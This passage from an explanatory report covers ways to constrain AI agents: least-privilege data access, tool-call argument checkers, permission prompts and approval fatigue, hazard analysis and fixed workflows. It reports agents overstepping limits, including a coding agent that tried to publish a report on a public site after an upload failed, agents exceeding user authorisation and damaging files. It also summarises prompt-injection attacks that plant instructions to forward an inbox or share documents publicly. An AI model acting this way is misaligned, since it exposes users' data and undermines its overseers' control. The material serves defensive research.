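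The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, applied these principles to agents in a January 2026 report. The report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that organisations may define purposes very broadly to cover everything an open-ended agent might do. A purpose such as "helping employees" could justify connecting the travel-booking agent to almost any database, while "booking and changing this trip" rules out most of them. The ICO also rejects giving an agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

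The people the regulator consulted disagreed about how much access agents should have at the start. Some wanted users to choose the sources in advance and perhaps add more once the agent had proved reliable. Others wanted wider access from the beginning, because context improves agents' results. For example, an agent that can see past trips will learn that an employee always wants an aisle seat, though the company could get the same benefit by recording that preference in a profile, without giving the agent access to five years of travel records.

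*ICO Tech Futures Report* (Gupte, 2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the ICO's report isn't formal guidance. The summary still advises organisations to enforce least privilege in their technical architecture. In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, and at about the same time it confirmed that it had made enquiries with several AI developers after reports of agents bypassing protections. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes the ICO's suggestion that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and set permissions. Such a register could also include a table of the agent's declared sources.

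One open legal question is how an organisation can comply with purpose limitation if it has no real control over what its agent collects (National Law Review, *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI*, 2026). The UK regulator's call for evidence closed in November, and Malcolm (*Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data*, 2026) expects the resulting guidance in spring 2027.

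Australia's Digital Transformation Agency takes a similar view in its addendum on agentic AI. It describes agents as taking in information from authorised sources and acting through approved tools, and it names least-privilege access as one suitable control. The agency also wants people to be able to observe and reverse what an agent does.

### When permitted sources reveal too much together

An agent can obey every entry in the table and still learn something it shouldn't. Suppose the travel-booking agent may read an employee's calendar, their taxi receipts and a public map. The calendar shows that they are busy every other Thursday afternoon, the receipts show where they go, and the map shows that the address is a cancer clinic. Together, the three sources suggest that the employee is ill. This is an example of the *aggregation problem*, in which combining sources reveals information that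 no single source does.

UK law gives extra protection to *special category data*, which includes information about health. The ICO warns that an agent may infer such data even when its purpose doesn't involve any, and tells organisations to assess that possibility in advance. People can make the same inferences, but an agent can make them about every employee in seconds.

Ordinary labels don't solve the problem. If the whole travel department may read the calendar and the receipts, and anyone may read the map, the join still lets the whole department read the conclusion. Protecting it requires a label stricter than the join, and somebody has to anticipate the dangerous combination to assign one. With $n$ sources, the number of combinations of two or more is

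$$2^n-n-1.$$

Twelve sources can be combined in 4,083 ways, which nobody will check by hand, but four can be combined in only 11. A short list of sources for each task therefore makes the check manageable and also serves data minimisation. The company could then decide, for example, that an agent which has read the taxi receipts may not open the calendar. But if the agent keeps a memory between trips, it can combine receipts it read in March with a calendar it reads in April, so the company has to clear that memory or apply the same rule to it.

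## Limiting which tools the agent may call and with what arguments

An agent that reads only approved fare data can still buy the wrong ticket, so a company can also limit the agent's tool calls. A list of permitted tools is a start, but a useful policy also sets conditions on the arguments, which somebody has to write for each kind of task.

### From proposed call to verdict

Suppose the travel-booking agent proposes this call:

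`book_flight(destination="Chicago", cabin="business", price=1450)`

A checker can process it in five steps:

1. It parses the text into a tool name and argument values, and refuses the call if the text is malformed.
2. It looks up the policy's rules for `book_flight`, and refuses the call if there are none.
3. It tests the values against each rule that forbids something, and refuses the call if one matches.
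4. It tests them against each rule that permits something, and lets the harness run the call if one matches.
5. If no rule matches, it refuses by default.

If the only rule permits `book_flight` when the cabin is economy and the price is at most $600, this call fails at step 5. An economy seat for $310 would pass at step 4. These steps don't use a model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same verdict.

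An agent can continue its task after a checker refuses one of its tool calls. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each of the checker's rules can specify one of three responses to a refused call: stop the agent, ask the user, or send the agent an error message and let it try something else. The error message is the default, so an agent that is refused a business-class seat can look for an economy seat instead.

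When an action fails, an agent may try a worse one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic reviewer blocked the attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

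### Why a tool's name isn't enough

Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to share a quarterly report with Alice. The agent has a tool called `share_document`, and a planted instruction tries to change how the agent uses it:

| Argument | What the user wanted | What the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| `recipient` | Alice | eve@external.com |
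| `permission` | View only | Edit |
| `scope` | Private | Public link |

A list of allowed tool names has to permit or forbid every call to a tool, whatever its arguments. When a tool shares a report by link, the checker also needs to test every argument. If it checked only that the link was view-only, the agent could still publish the report through a public link.

Shi and colleagues compared their checker with a defence that asks a model which tools a task needs and removes the rest. The defence let through more attacks and completed fewer tasks than the checker, because it could only remove a tool entirely or allow every use of it.

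*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore applies least privilege at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, and which argument values the agent may use. The travel-booking agent might see four tools but need only the seat search for its current step, and only with Tuesday as the date.

Some arguments are much easier to check than others. Software can compare a price with a limit, but a tool that runs programs may take a single argument that can contain almost anything, which is much harder to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file.

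### How Progent changes a policy during a task

A Progent rule permits or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, for example:

`allow book_flight when cabin == "economy" and price <= 600`

The conditions can also check whether a value is on a list or matches a text pattern, such as an email address at the company's domain.

A fixed policy is awkward when the tools a task requires depend on data the agent reads along the way. In the main example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The tasks turn out to be summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's account on the workplace chat service Slack, which requires three more tools. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, which would require another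 tool.

In Progent, a language model proposes changes to the policy as the task goes on. Since this model reads tool results, an attacker may be able to influence it. Software therefore compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P).$$

Any other change is an *expansion* and needs approval. Progent checks for expansions with an *SMT solver*, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that $P'$ would allow and $P$ would not. Suppose $P$ allows economy flights up to $600. Lowering the limit to $400 passes the test, but also allowing any cabin would make the change an expansion, because the agent could now book a $350 business-class seat.

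This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, but the solver can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate. Adding the Slack tools and adding the tool for forwarding emails both count as expansions, so someone or something else has to decide whether each is legitimate.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver's test therefore blocked nothing, so the low figures show that the model wrote good policies.

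In other tests on AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task. Automatically denying every expansion stopped slightly more attacks than approving every expansion, though it would also prevent the agent from posting the Slack summary. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to approve.

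*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that text planted in tool results could loosen those policies. The solver's test addresses the second problem only if whoever reviews the policy expansions rejects the bad ones.

### Restricting arguments while the model writes them

Progent checks a call after the model has written it, while CoDA, built by Cardei and colleagues, restricts the call as the model writes it. CoDA works with *diffusion language models*, which start from a sequence of random or blank tokens (words or pieces of words) and revise the whole sequence over many steps. Most language models instead write one token at a time.

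At each step, CoDA does the following:

1. It takes the model's current probabilities for the token at every position.
2. It reads off the most likely draft and finds the tool name and the sensitive arguments.
3. It removes the probability of any value the policy doesn't permit.
4. It passes the corrected probabilities back, and the model continues revising.

In the third step, CoDA replaces the model's prediction $\hat{x}$ with the closest prediction that fits the policy,

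$$\tilde{x}=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal{F}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\hat{x}),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of predictions that fit the policy and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose the model gives Eve a 70% chance of being the recipient, Alice 20% and Bob 10%, and the policy permits only Alice and Bob. If each name is one token, Alice's chance becomes two thirds and Bob's one third. Longer names need more care. If "Al-ice" and "B-ob" each have two tokens, checking the tokens separately would also permit "Al-ob", so CoDA keeps track of complete values.

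The researchers tested CoDA on AgentDojo against an attacker that could try up to 100 versions of a planted instruction in each scenario and learn from its failures. They compared hand-made policies with policies selected by GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The table gives the results for the diffusion model DiffusionGemma. Each cell gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, followed by the share of tasks the agent completed under attack.

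| Setting | No policy | Hand-made policy | Model-selected policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.2% / 62.9% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 48.1–51.9% |
| Workspace | 28.6% / 50.0% | 0% / 51.7% | 0% / 45.8–54.2% |
| Travel | 74.1% / 25.2% | 0% / 68.8% | 0% / 60.0–65.7% |
| Banking | 77.8% / 54.2% | 0% / 44.4% | 9.0–12.5% / 50.7–54.9% |

No attack succeeded under the hand-made policies, including in tests with a second diffusion model. But those policies began as model drafts, which people checked and revised over several rounds, partly using test results. Cardei and colleagues call them an upper bound. The 0% success rate shows that CoDA can enforce a good policy against a persistent attacker, but not how often a company would have one.

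Model-selected policies were too loose in banking, where the agent completed more tasks than with hand-made policies but some attacks succeeded. In Slack, they stopped every attack but seem to have been too strict, because the agent completed fewer tasks. It also completed fewer Slack tasks under AgentDojo's standard attacks, at about 43% with model-selected policies and 57% with hand-made ones.

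In one banking task, a user asks for a refund to a particular account number. Claude Opus 5 permitted only two tools, one to look up recent transactions and one to send money, and restricted the recipient to that account. These restrictions are sensible, but CoDA's banking rules cover recipients and new passwords but not amounts, so the agent could still send the wrong amount. If the account number appears only in a file, CoDA has no permitted value to compare it with, so the restriction on recipients has no effect. In the travel setting, CoDA instead withholds the action until an approved source supplies the value.

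Restricting the call throughout generation seems to matter. Under attack, the agent completed 44.4% of the banking tasks when the hand-made policies applied throughout, and none when the same policies applied only at the last step. However, the last-step version forces a correction onto nearly finished text, whereas an ordinary checker tells the agent why it refused a call and lets it try again. The comparison therefore doesn't show that CoDA works better than a checker like Progent's. CoDA also needs a diffusion model and access to its probabilities, while Progent works with any agent that makes tool calls.

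### Who writes the permissions

Somebody still has to decide that Alice may receive the report and Eve may not. A developer can write such rules in advance, but they will be the same for every user. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine a rule that allows an agent to send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate a traveller who uses a specialist booking service and be too loose for one who never wants to share a passport number.

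In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto proposes that a named person in the organisation write a mandate with an expiry date and name someone to decide cases it doesn't cover. Fixed rules would allow, deny or escalate each action, and a model could then make the verdict stricter but never more lenient. The proposal makes it clear who is responsible for a bad rule, but no experiments support it.

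A model can also write permissions for each task, as in Progent and CoDA. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the smallest set of permissions the request needs before the agent reads any outside data. Every action with side effects must have support in the user's own request. Text that an attacker plants in an email can't influence the permissions, because they are set before the agent reads it. But the request may be too vague to show much about what the user allows. For example, an employee who writes "sort out my trip" hasn't said whether the agent may cancel the hotel.

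*AgentCap* (2026) adds a check on where sensitive values come from. A payment passes if the user named the recipient, even if the name also appears in an untrusted document, and fails if the name appears only in such a document. This fixes the weakness in ProvenanceGuard, which counts planted emails as evidence.

The remaining option is to ask the user. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for tailoring permissions to each user. Many required little work from users, defined policies formally, or enforced them without AI, but none fully did all three. The five commercial agents they examined mostly relied on either frequent prompts or automatic reviewers that users could barely inspect or control.

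### Approval fatigue

People who receive many permission prompts may stop reading them, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accepted 93% of prompts, and a later post from the company gives 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the commands were probably safe.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

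The testers may have been less careful than usual because the code wasn't theirs, and Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default. Still, the difference is very large. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also found problems with user review, which contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

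The wording and size of a request probably matter too. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests. An employee may likewise look more closely at one proposed itinerary than at twelve separate tool calls.

Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so most planted instructions don't reach it and the agent can't argue for a bad action. In an early test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up proposed code changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic acknowledges that auto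 mode could be worse than manual review for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Users could avoid many approval prompts by setting general rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with approving each action and with automatic review. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their requests. Participants who set rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

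The users' rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But this group blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until a prompt appeared. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when prompted.

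The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show why the rules did worse. The study was also short and used far fewer than 50 prompts, the number after which Anthropic's testers missed almost everything. A company might get better results if a travel manager set common cases to "allow" or "never" and kept "ask" for unusual ones.

Turning users' past approvals into standing permissions would be a mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, tiredness or a need to keep working.

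### Deriving permissions from hazards

Whoever writes the permissions has to work out what could go wrong. Engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields do this with a method called *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which looks for dangerous interactions between parts that may each be working correctly. As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, analysts describe the system as controllers that act on processes and receive feedback, list the control actions that would be unsafe, and trace how each could happen. An agent's control actions are mostly tool calls.

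In STPA, a *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Analysts can derive a constraint by negating a hazard. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), for example, the hazard that an agent sends sensitive data to outsiders becomes the constraint that it must not do so. A checker can't enforce this constraint until someone defines "sensitive" and "outsiders" in terms it can test.

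*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works through the whole process for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The user agrees to move the meeting, and the agent reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as intended.

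The analysis goes like this:

1. *People affected*: the user and the other people at the meeting.
2. *What they value*: privacy for the user, and prompt notice of changes for the others.
3. *Possible losses*: a leak of private information, or late notice.
4. *Behaviour that could cause a loss*: for example, an email that gives the reason for a change.
5. *Requirements*: emails contain only essential details of the event, with private information left out unless the user authorises it, and everyone at the meeting hears about a change promptly.
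6. *Specifications*: the details of an event are private to the people attending it, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. After each change, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

Forbidding the email tool would protect the user's privacy, but the agent could not tell attendees that a meeting had changed. Doshi and colleagues therefore sort behaviour into four groups. The checker blocks private data from going into an email, requires a notice to each attendee after a change, allows the first such notice without confirmation, and asks the user before any private information goes out. Enforcing this requires information-flow labels and a rule about the order of actions, as well as tests on arguments.

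Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the policy but none with it, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people under the policy. The result applies only to the model, assumes the labels are correct and doesn't cover longer sequences. They had not yet built a checker for a working agent.

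For the travel-booking agent, a similar analysis might produce these rules:

| Loss | Unsafe call | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The company overpays | `book_flight` with `cabin="business"` and no urgent reason | Permit economy, and ask a manager about business class |
| A client learns about an employee's illness | `send_email` to the client with the reason for a change | Permit only a standard message with the new time |
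| Someone changes where refunds go | `update_account` with a new account number | Forbid |

The method can't find losses that nobody thinks of, but it does make the company consider people who never use the agent, such as the client. A list that starts from the agent's tools could easily leave these people out.

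## Workflows in which code decides the next step

Rules about tool calls can stop a travel-booking agent from buying a business-class seat, but they can't make it check the distance or finish the booking. A workflow can, because a program fixes the order of the steps and calls the model only for some of them. For the travel manual, the program might look like this:

```
trip = model("Extract the origin, destination, date and reason", email)
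distance = check_distance(trip.origin, trip.destination)

if distance < 500:
    book_train(trip)
elif economy_seat_available(trip):
    book_flight(trip, cabin="economy")
elif model("Is this reason urgent? Answer yes or no.", trip.reason) == "yes":
    book_flight(trip, cabin="business")
else:
    book_train(trip)
```

The distance check runs on every trip, whatever the model writes. The model answers at most two questions, but if it accepts a weak excuse as urgent, the employee flies business class. The model can therefore influence which branch the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

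### How Anthropic's advice has developed

Anthropic's guide of December 2024, which distinguished workflows from agents, described five common kinds of workflow:

- *Prompt chaining*: each model call works on the output of the previous one, and code can check the result in between.
- *Routing*: a model or an ordinary classifier sorts requests into types, and each type has its own follow-up steps.
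- *Parallelization*: several calls work at once, either on separate parts of a task or on the same question so that code can combine their answers.
- *Orchestrator-workers*: one model splits a task into subtasks and gives them to other model calls.
- *Evaluator-optimizer*: one call writes a draft and another criticises it, in a loop.

The orchestrator pattern is close to an agent because the orchestrator chooses the subtasks itself. The guide advised developers to start with the simplest design and add complexity only when it improved results.

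In 2026, Anthropic began letting Claude write the workflow. In a *dynamic workflow*, a feature of Claude Code, Claude writes a script for the task and ordinary software runs it. The script starts other agents, called subagents, and holds the loops, branches and intermediate results. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons for using dynamic workflows. On long tasks in a single context, Claude may stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own findings when asked to check them. It can also lose track of details in the original request, including prohibitions, as the harness repeatedly summarises the history to save space. The post bases these reasons on observations from use and gives no measured rates. It also warns that dynamic workflows can use many more tokens.

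According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can read the script before it runs and save it for later tasks. The software also blocks the script from reading the clock or generating random numbers, so that a restarted run repeats the same calls. But each subagent chooses its own tool calls, under the session's usual permissions. If Claude leaves the distance check out of the script, running the script exactly as written won't add it.

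### Blueprint First, Model Second

Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, describe a stricter system built at Alibaba. It works like this:

1. Someone who knows the procedure writes it as a program, called a *blueprint*. A model can draft the code from a plain-language description, and the person corrects it.
2. The blueprint fixes the steps, the branches and the points at which it calls the model.
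3. An engine runs the blueprint. At a model step, it sends a narrow request, such as to identify the three objects using the most memory and return them in a set format.
4. Code checks the format of the answer. It can also test a *precondition* before a step and a *postcondition* after it.
5. If a condition fails, the engine stops at that step and reports which one it was.

Within a step, the model decides how to interpret the data and what to write. For instance, when the system plans a holiday, code removes every restaurant the traveller has already visited, and the model picks one from the rest, so it can't repeat a restaurant.

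The researchers tested the system on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans a multi-day trip. Each plan has to satisfy *commonsense constraints*, such as returning to the starting city, and *hard constraints* stated by the traveller, such as a budget. They compared the system with ReAct, a standard agent design that alternates reasoning with tool calls, and ATLAS, a Google system in which several specialised agents search, plan and verify. All three systems used Claude Sonnet 4.

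| System | Met every constraint | Met all commonsense constraints | Met all hard constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10.40% | 16.50% | 39.10% |
| ATLAS | 18.00% | 31.00% | 42.00% |
| Blueprint | 35.56% | 54.44% | 38.89% |

The blueprint did much better on commonsense constraints, many of which its authors had written into the code. It did slightly worse than ATLAS on the traveller's own requirements, which it left mostly to the model. Qiu and colleagues expect that coded checks on those requirements would close the gap, but did not test this. Almost two thirds of the blueprint's plans still broke at least one constraint.

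Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports 11 violations of commonsense constraints in 1,000 plans, compared with 275 for ATLAS. But if 54.44% of the blueprint's plans met all those constraints, about 456 plans must have violated at least one. The blueprint's three percentages equal 64, 98 and 70 out of 180, which is the size of TravelPlanner's validation set. Three runs of 1,000 tasks can't average to those values, so the comparison with ATLAS may mix two sets of tasks.

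The blueprint might also have won just because it contained rules that the other agents had never seen. To test this, the researchers put the same rules into the other agents' prompts and ran 100 tasks. ReAct scored 17.00, ATLAS 24.50 and the blueprint 37.20. This test directly compares telling a model the rules with enforcing them in code, and the result agrees with the benchmarks in which agents skipped required steps despite having the manual. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, because the score is supposed to be the average share of constraints that a plan meets, and by that definition the blueprint's main results would give about 71.

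Every system did worse on longer trips. The blueprint's success rate fell from 52.1% on three-day trips to 24.6% on seven-day trips, and ATLAS's fell from 22.3% to 7.8%. The ratio of the blueprint's rate to ATLAS's rose from 2.3 to 3.2, which supports Qiu and colleagues' claim that the blueprint's advantage grows with complexity, but the gap between the rates narrowed from about 30 percentage points to 17.

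They also tried two benchmarks unrelated to travel. On 30 simulated science experiments from ScienceWorld, the blueprint system solved 56.7% and ReAct 43.3%, a difference of four tasks. The blueprint system also took fewer steps, averaging 16.6 to ReAct's 22.3. The paper reports its average success rate over three runs as 70.4%, but doesn't explain why the run used for the comparison scored so much lower.

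ALFWorld tests agents on simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away. The blueprint system completed 97.0% of 134 tasks, and ReAct completed 91.0%. Two other designs, which let the agent reflect on a failure and try up to three times, reached 95.5%, two tasks fewer than the blueprint system. The blueprint system took more steps than ReAct, 16.8 against 14.0. Agents that chose their own steps already did well on these tasks, so fixing the path added little.

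### Two workflows in production

Alibaba also uses blueprints to diagnose software failures, including Java programs that run out of memory. Engineers investigate these failures with a *heap dump*, a copy of what the program holds in memory. Making the copy freezes the program, so customers have to wait if the machine is still serving them. The blueprint therefore has a precondition that blocks the dump until the machhas stopped receiving traffic. After the company added the precondition, the number of dumps taken on machines in use fell from about six per quarter to zero.

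The blueprint calls the model twice, once to explain the cause and once to suggest a fix. A draft report now takes about five minutes, where an engineer used to need about 30. Engineers accept around 60% of the drafts unchanged and another 30% after a small edit.

The other workflow sorts about 800 groups of Android crashes a day. If it can't match a crash to a place in the source code, it passes the crash to a person, so the model never guesses which team is responsible. It issues a draft only if it has found a code change that might be the cause. The share of false reports fell from roughly 30% to 8%, and the time to a draft from about four hours to eight minutes.

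These are rounded internal figures, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. The time savings are relative to manual work, so an ordinary agent might have saved as much. The evidence for the conditions is more specific. When the researchers removed one condition from each workflow in test runs, the Java workflow reported a nonexistent memory leak from empty data, and the Android workflow identified a nonexistent file as the cause. However, a checker could apply the heap-dump precondition to an agent that chooses its own steps, so some of the benefit may come from the conditions rather than the fixed path. In both workflows, the model also can't change anything by itself, and a person reviews every draft.

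### Plans fixed before the agent reads untrusted data

A blueprint needs an expert for every kind of task. A less strict option lets the model choose the steps for each request, but fixes them before the model reads anything an outsider could have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

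| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never sees the results | Requests that nobody foresaw, and any reasoning about results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls in advance and then carries them out | Choosing a step in light of an earlier result |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't split into separate documents |
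| Dual LLM | A planner handles untrusted text only through variables | Tasks whose instructions are in the untrusted text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Steps that the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on the prompt's exact wording |

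CaMeL, the system that combines a written program with labels on data, is an example of code-then-execute.

As with the dual LLM pattern, planted text can't add a step to a fixed plan but can change what goes into the planned steps. In an example from the paper, text hidden in a calendar entry alters the body of an email to the user's boss. The damage can be greater with more general tools. If the plan specifies only that the agent will find and move files, an attacker could have it find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

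A fixed plan also stops the agent from reacting to results. An agent that queries a database can't write a better query when the result doesn't answer the question, and an agent that planned to book an economy seat can't switch to a train when the cabin is full. A program with branches can make that switch. For a booking assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns as suitable, but not plan-then-execute.

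A fixed plan can still be wrong. If the model plans to book the flight before checking the distance, the agent will follow that order. But software can check a complete plan before any of it runs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a design that does this using fixed security policies. A company could add the travel manual's rules to those policies.

### Where structure pays for itself

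One system can use several of these designs at once. *On Building Reliable Agents*, which is one practitioner's unreviewed draft, describes a request to clean up a product catalogue that passes through four degrees of freedom:

1. A general agent decides that it needs the brand of each product, and delegates this to a specialised agent.
2. The specialised agent chooses a tool that transforms a column of data.
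3. The tool is a workflow. It always collects the product names, removes duplicates, finds a brand for each name and fills in the column.
4. To find each brand, the workflow calls a model that has no tools and sees one product name.

The general agent could respond to almost any request, but the model that reads a product name can only return a brand. Similarly, a travel-booking agent could discuss an itinerary freely with an employee and then call a fixed workflow to make the booking.

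The draft argues that structure is worth building when it costs less than the failures it prevents. For a task that a company repeats $N$ times, this can be written as

$$S < N(p_0-p_1)L,$$

where $S$ is the cost of building and maintaining the workflow, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of failure without and with it, and $L$ is the average cost of a failure. Suppose a booking workflow costs $4,000 and cuts failures from 10% to 2%, and a failed booking costs $100. These numbers are invented. The workflow saves $8 per trip, so it pays for itself after 500 trips. For a single sales tour, it would be a waste of money.

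By the same reasoning, the draft advises against structure when the work is new each time, when the rules change quickly or when failures do little harm. Its author built a system that writes database queries. For a large remote database, where a bad query can waste minutes, the system checks a plan first. For a small local one, the agent just tries a query and fixes it if it fails.

Structure also limits what users can do. In another of the author's systems, a model wrote its own code for charts, and about 70% of the charts were correct. After he limited it to a set of templates, about 95% were correct, but users could no longer add their own annotations. These figures come from one developer, who gives no details of how he measured them.

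Qiu and colleagues give some idea of $S$. Their three example blueprints have 87 to 332 lines of code. Of 53 workflows that people wrote with a model's help, more than 90% passed a basic test and a review within five rounds of revision. Some of the rest had contradictory business rules, which someone had to reconcile before any program could follow them. These figures don't include the time needed to keep a blueprint up to date.

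### Whether better models make workflows obsolete

The most common objection to hand-built structure is that it makes up for weaknesses that the next model won't have. For example, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes a routine that developers added to clear the context because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context filled up. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, but the routine was still there. According to AI Engineer's *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, the routine then slowed the agent down and sometimes threw away saved context by mistake.

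Removing structure can also improve results directly. In many harnesses, everything a tool returns goes into the model's context. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when Anthropic let the model write code to filter those results.

This is a good reason to keep testing whether each part of a workflow still helps. But the context routine made up for a flaw in a model, while the ban on short flights is company policy, which a better model doesn't change. Even Anthropic, which advises removing structure, makes an exception for actions that are hard to reverse. It suggests giving them dedicated tools so that the harness can read the arguments and prompt for confirmation.

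A better model might follow the manual so reliably that turning it into code isn't worth the effort. The TravelPlanner results give this some support. The blueprint led ATLAS by about 18 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, but by only 5 (40% against 35%) with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5.2, the blueprint scored 34.1% and the best of the other designs scored 15.6%, but there was no ATLAS result for that model. The researchers didn't test any of the leading models of late 2026.

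*On Building Reliable Agents* replies that structure costs less, however capable the model is. Code can compare a distance with 500 almost instantly and gives the same answer every time, while a model takes longer, costs more and occasionally gets it wrong. Dynamic workflows are also evidence against the strongest version of the objection. Anthropic attributes them to Claude having become capable enough to write a suitable script, so in this case a better model led to more plans being held in code.

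### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Workflows depend on answers that code can read, such as "yes", a date or a list with named fields. A model does much of its reasoning by writing it out, so if it has to begin with "yes" or "no", it may commit to an answer before it has reasoned through the question. *On Building Reliable Agents* cites Tam and colleagues, who found that strict formats can make models reason less accurately, and Park and colleagues, who found that forcing each word to fit a grammar distorts the model's probabilities.

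The draft's author saw the same effect in his own tests of standard models. He thinks it has become much smaller in models trained to reason before they answer, but he gives no measurements.

A workflow can avoid much of the problem by letting the model reason freely and asking for the fixed format only at the end. Anthropic recommends giving a model enough room to think before it commits itself, and choosing formats close to ordinary text. Anthropic's dynamic workflows check the format of a subagent's answer after it is written and retry if the format is wrong, stopping after five attempts.

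### Inputs that don't fit the path

Fixed paths also work badly when the right steps depend on something nobody knows in advance. The blueprint system failed on ScienceWorld tasks about growing plants and genetics, which require discovery along the way, although ReAct failed too. Qiu and colleagues accept that free agents suit open-ended problems better.

For everything else, they reply that a workflow can fail visibly. The Android workflow has no steps for crashes in one kind of code, so it stops and reports that. An agent that chooses its own steps might instead produce a plausible but wrong explanation, and somebody would have to notice the error.

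But a workflow can respond to an unusual input only if some condition tests for it. Suppose an employee writes, "Chicago on Tuesday, but I've just had surgery and can't sit for more than an hour." The first step of the travel workflow extracts an origin, a destination, a date and a reason. The surgery fits none of these, so the model may leave it out, in which case the later steps will run normally and book an ordinary economy seat. The company could add a field for anything in the email that the other fields don't cover, and have the program stop whenever that field isn't empty. This would catch the surgery if the model identifies it as relevant.

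## Checking a free agent's steps against a formal procedure

An agent that chose its own steps could read the line about surgery and look for a trip with a long stopover, even though nobody had written a branch for that. The company would still want it to follow the travel manual. A checker can allow both by comparing each proposed call with a formal version of the manual and leaving every other choice to the agent.

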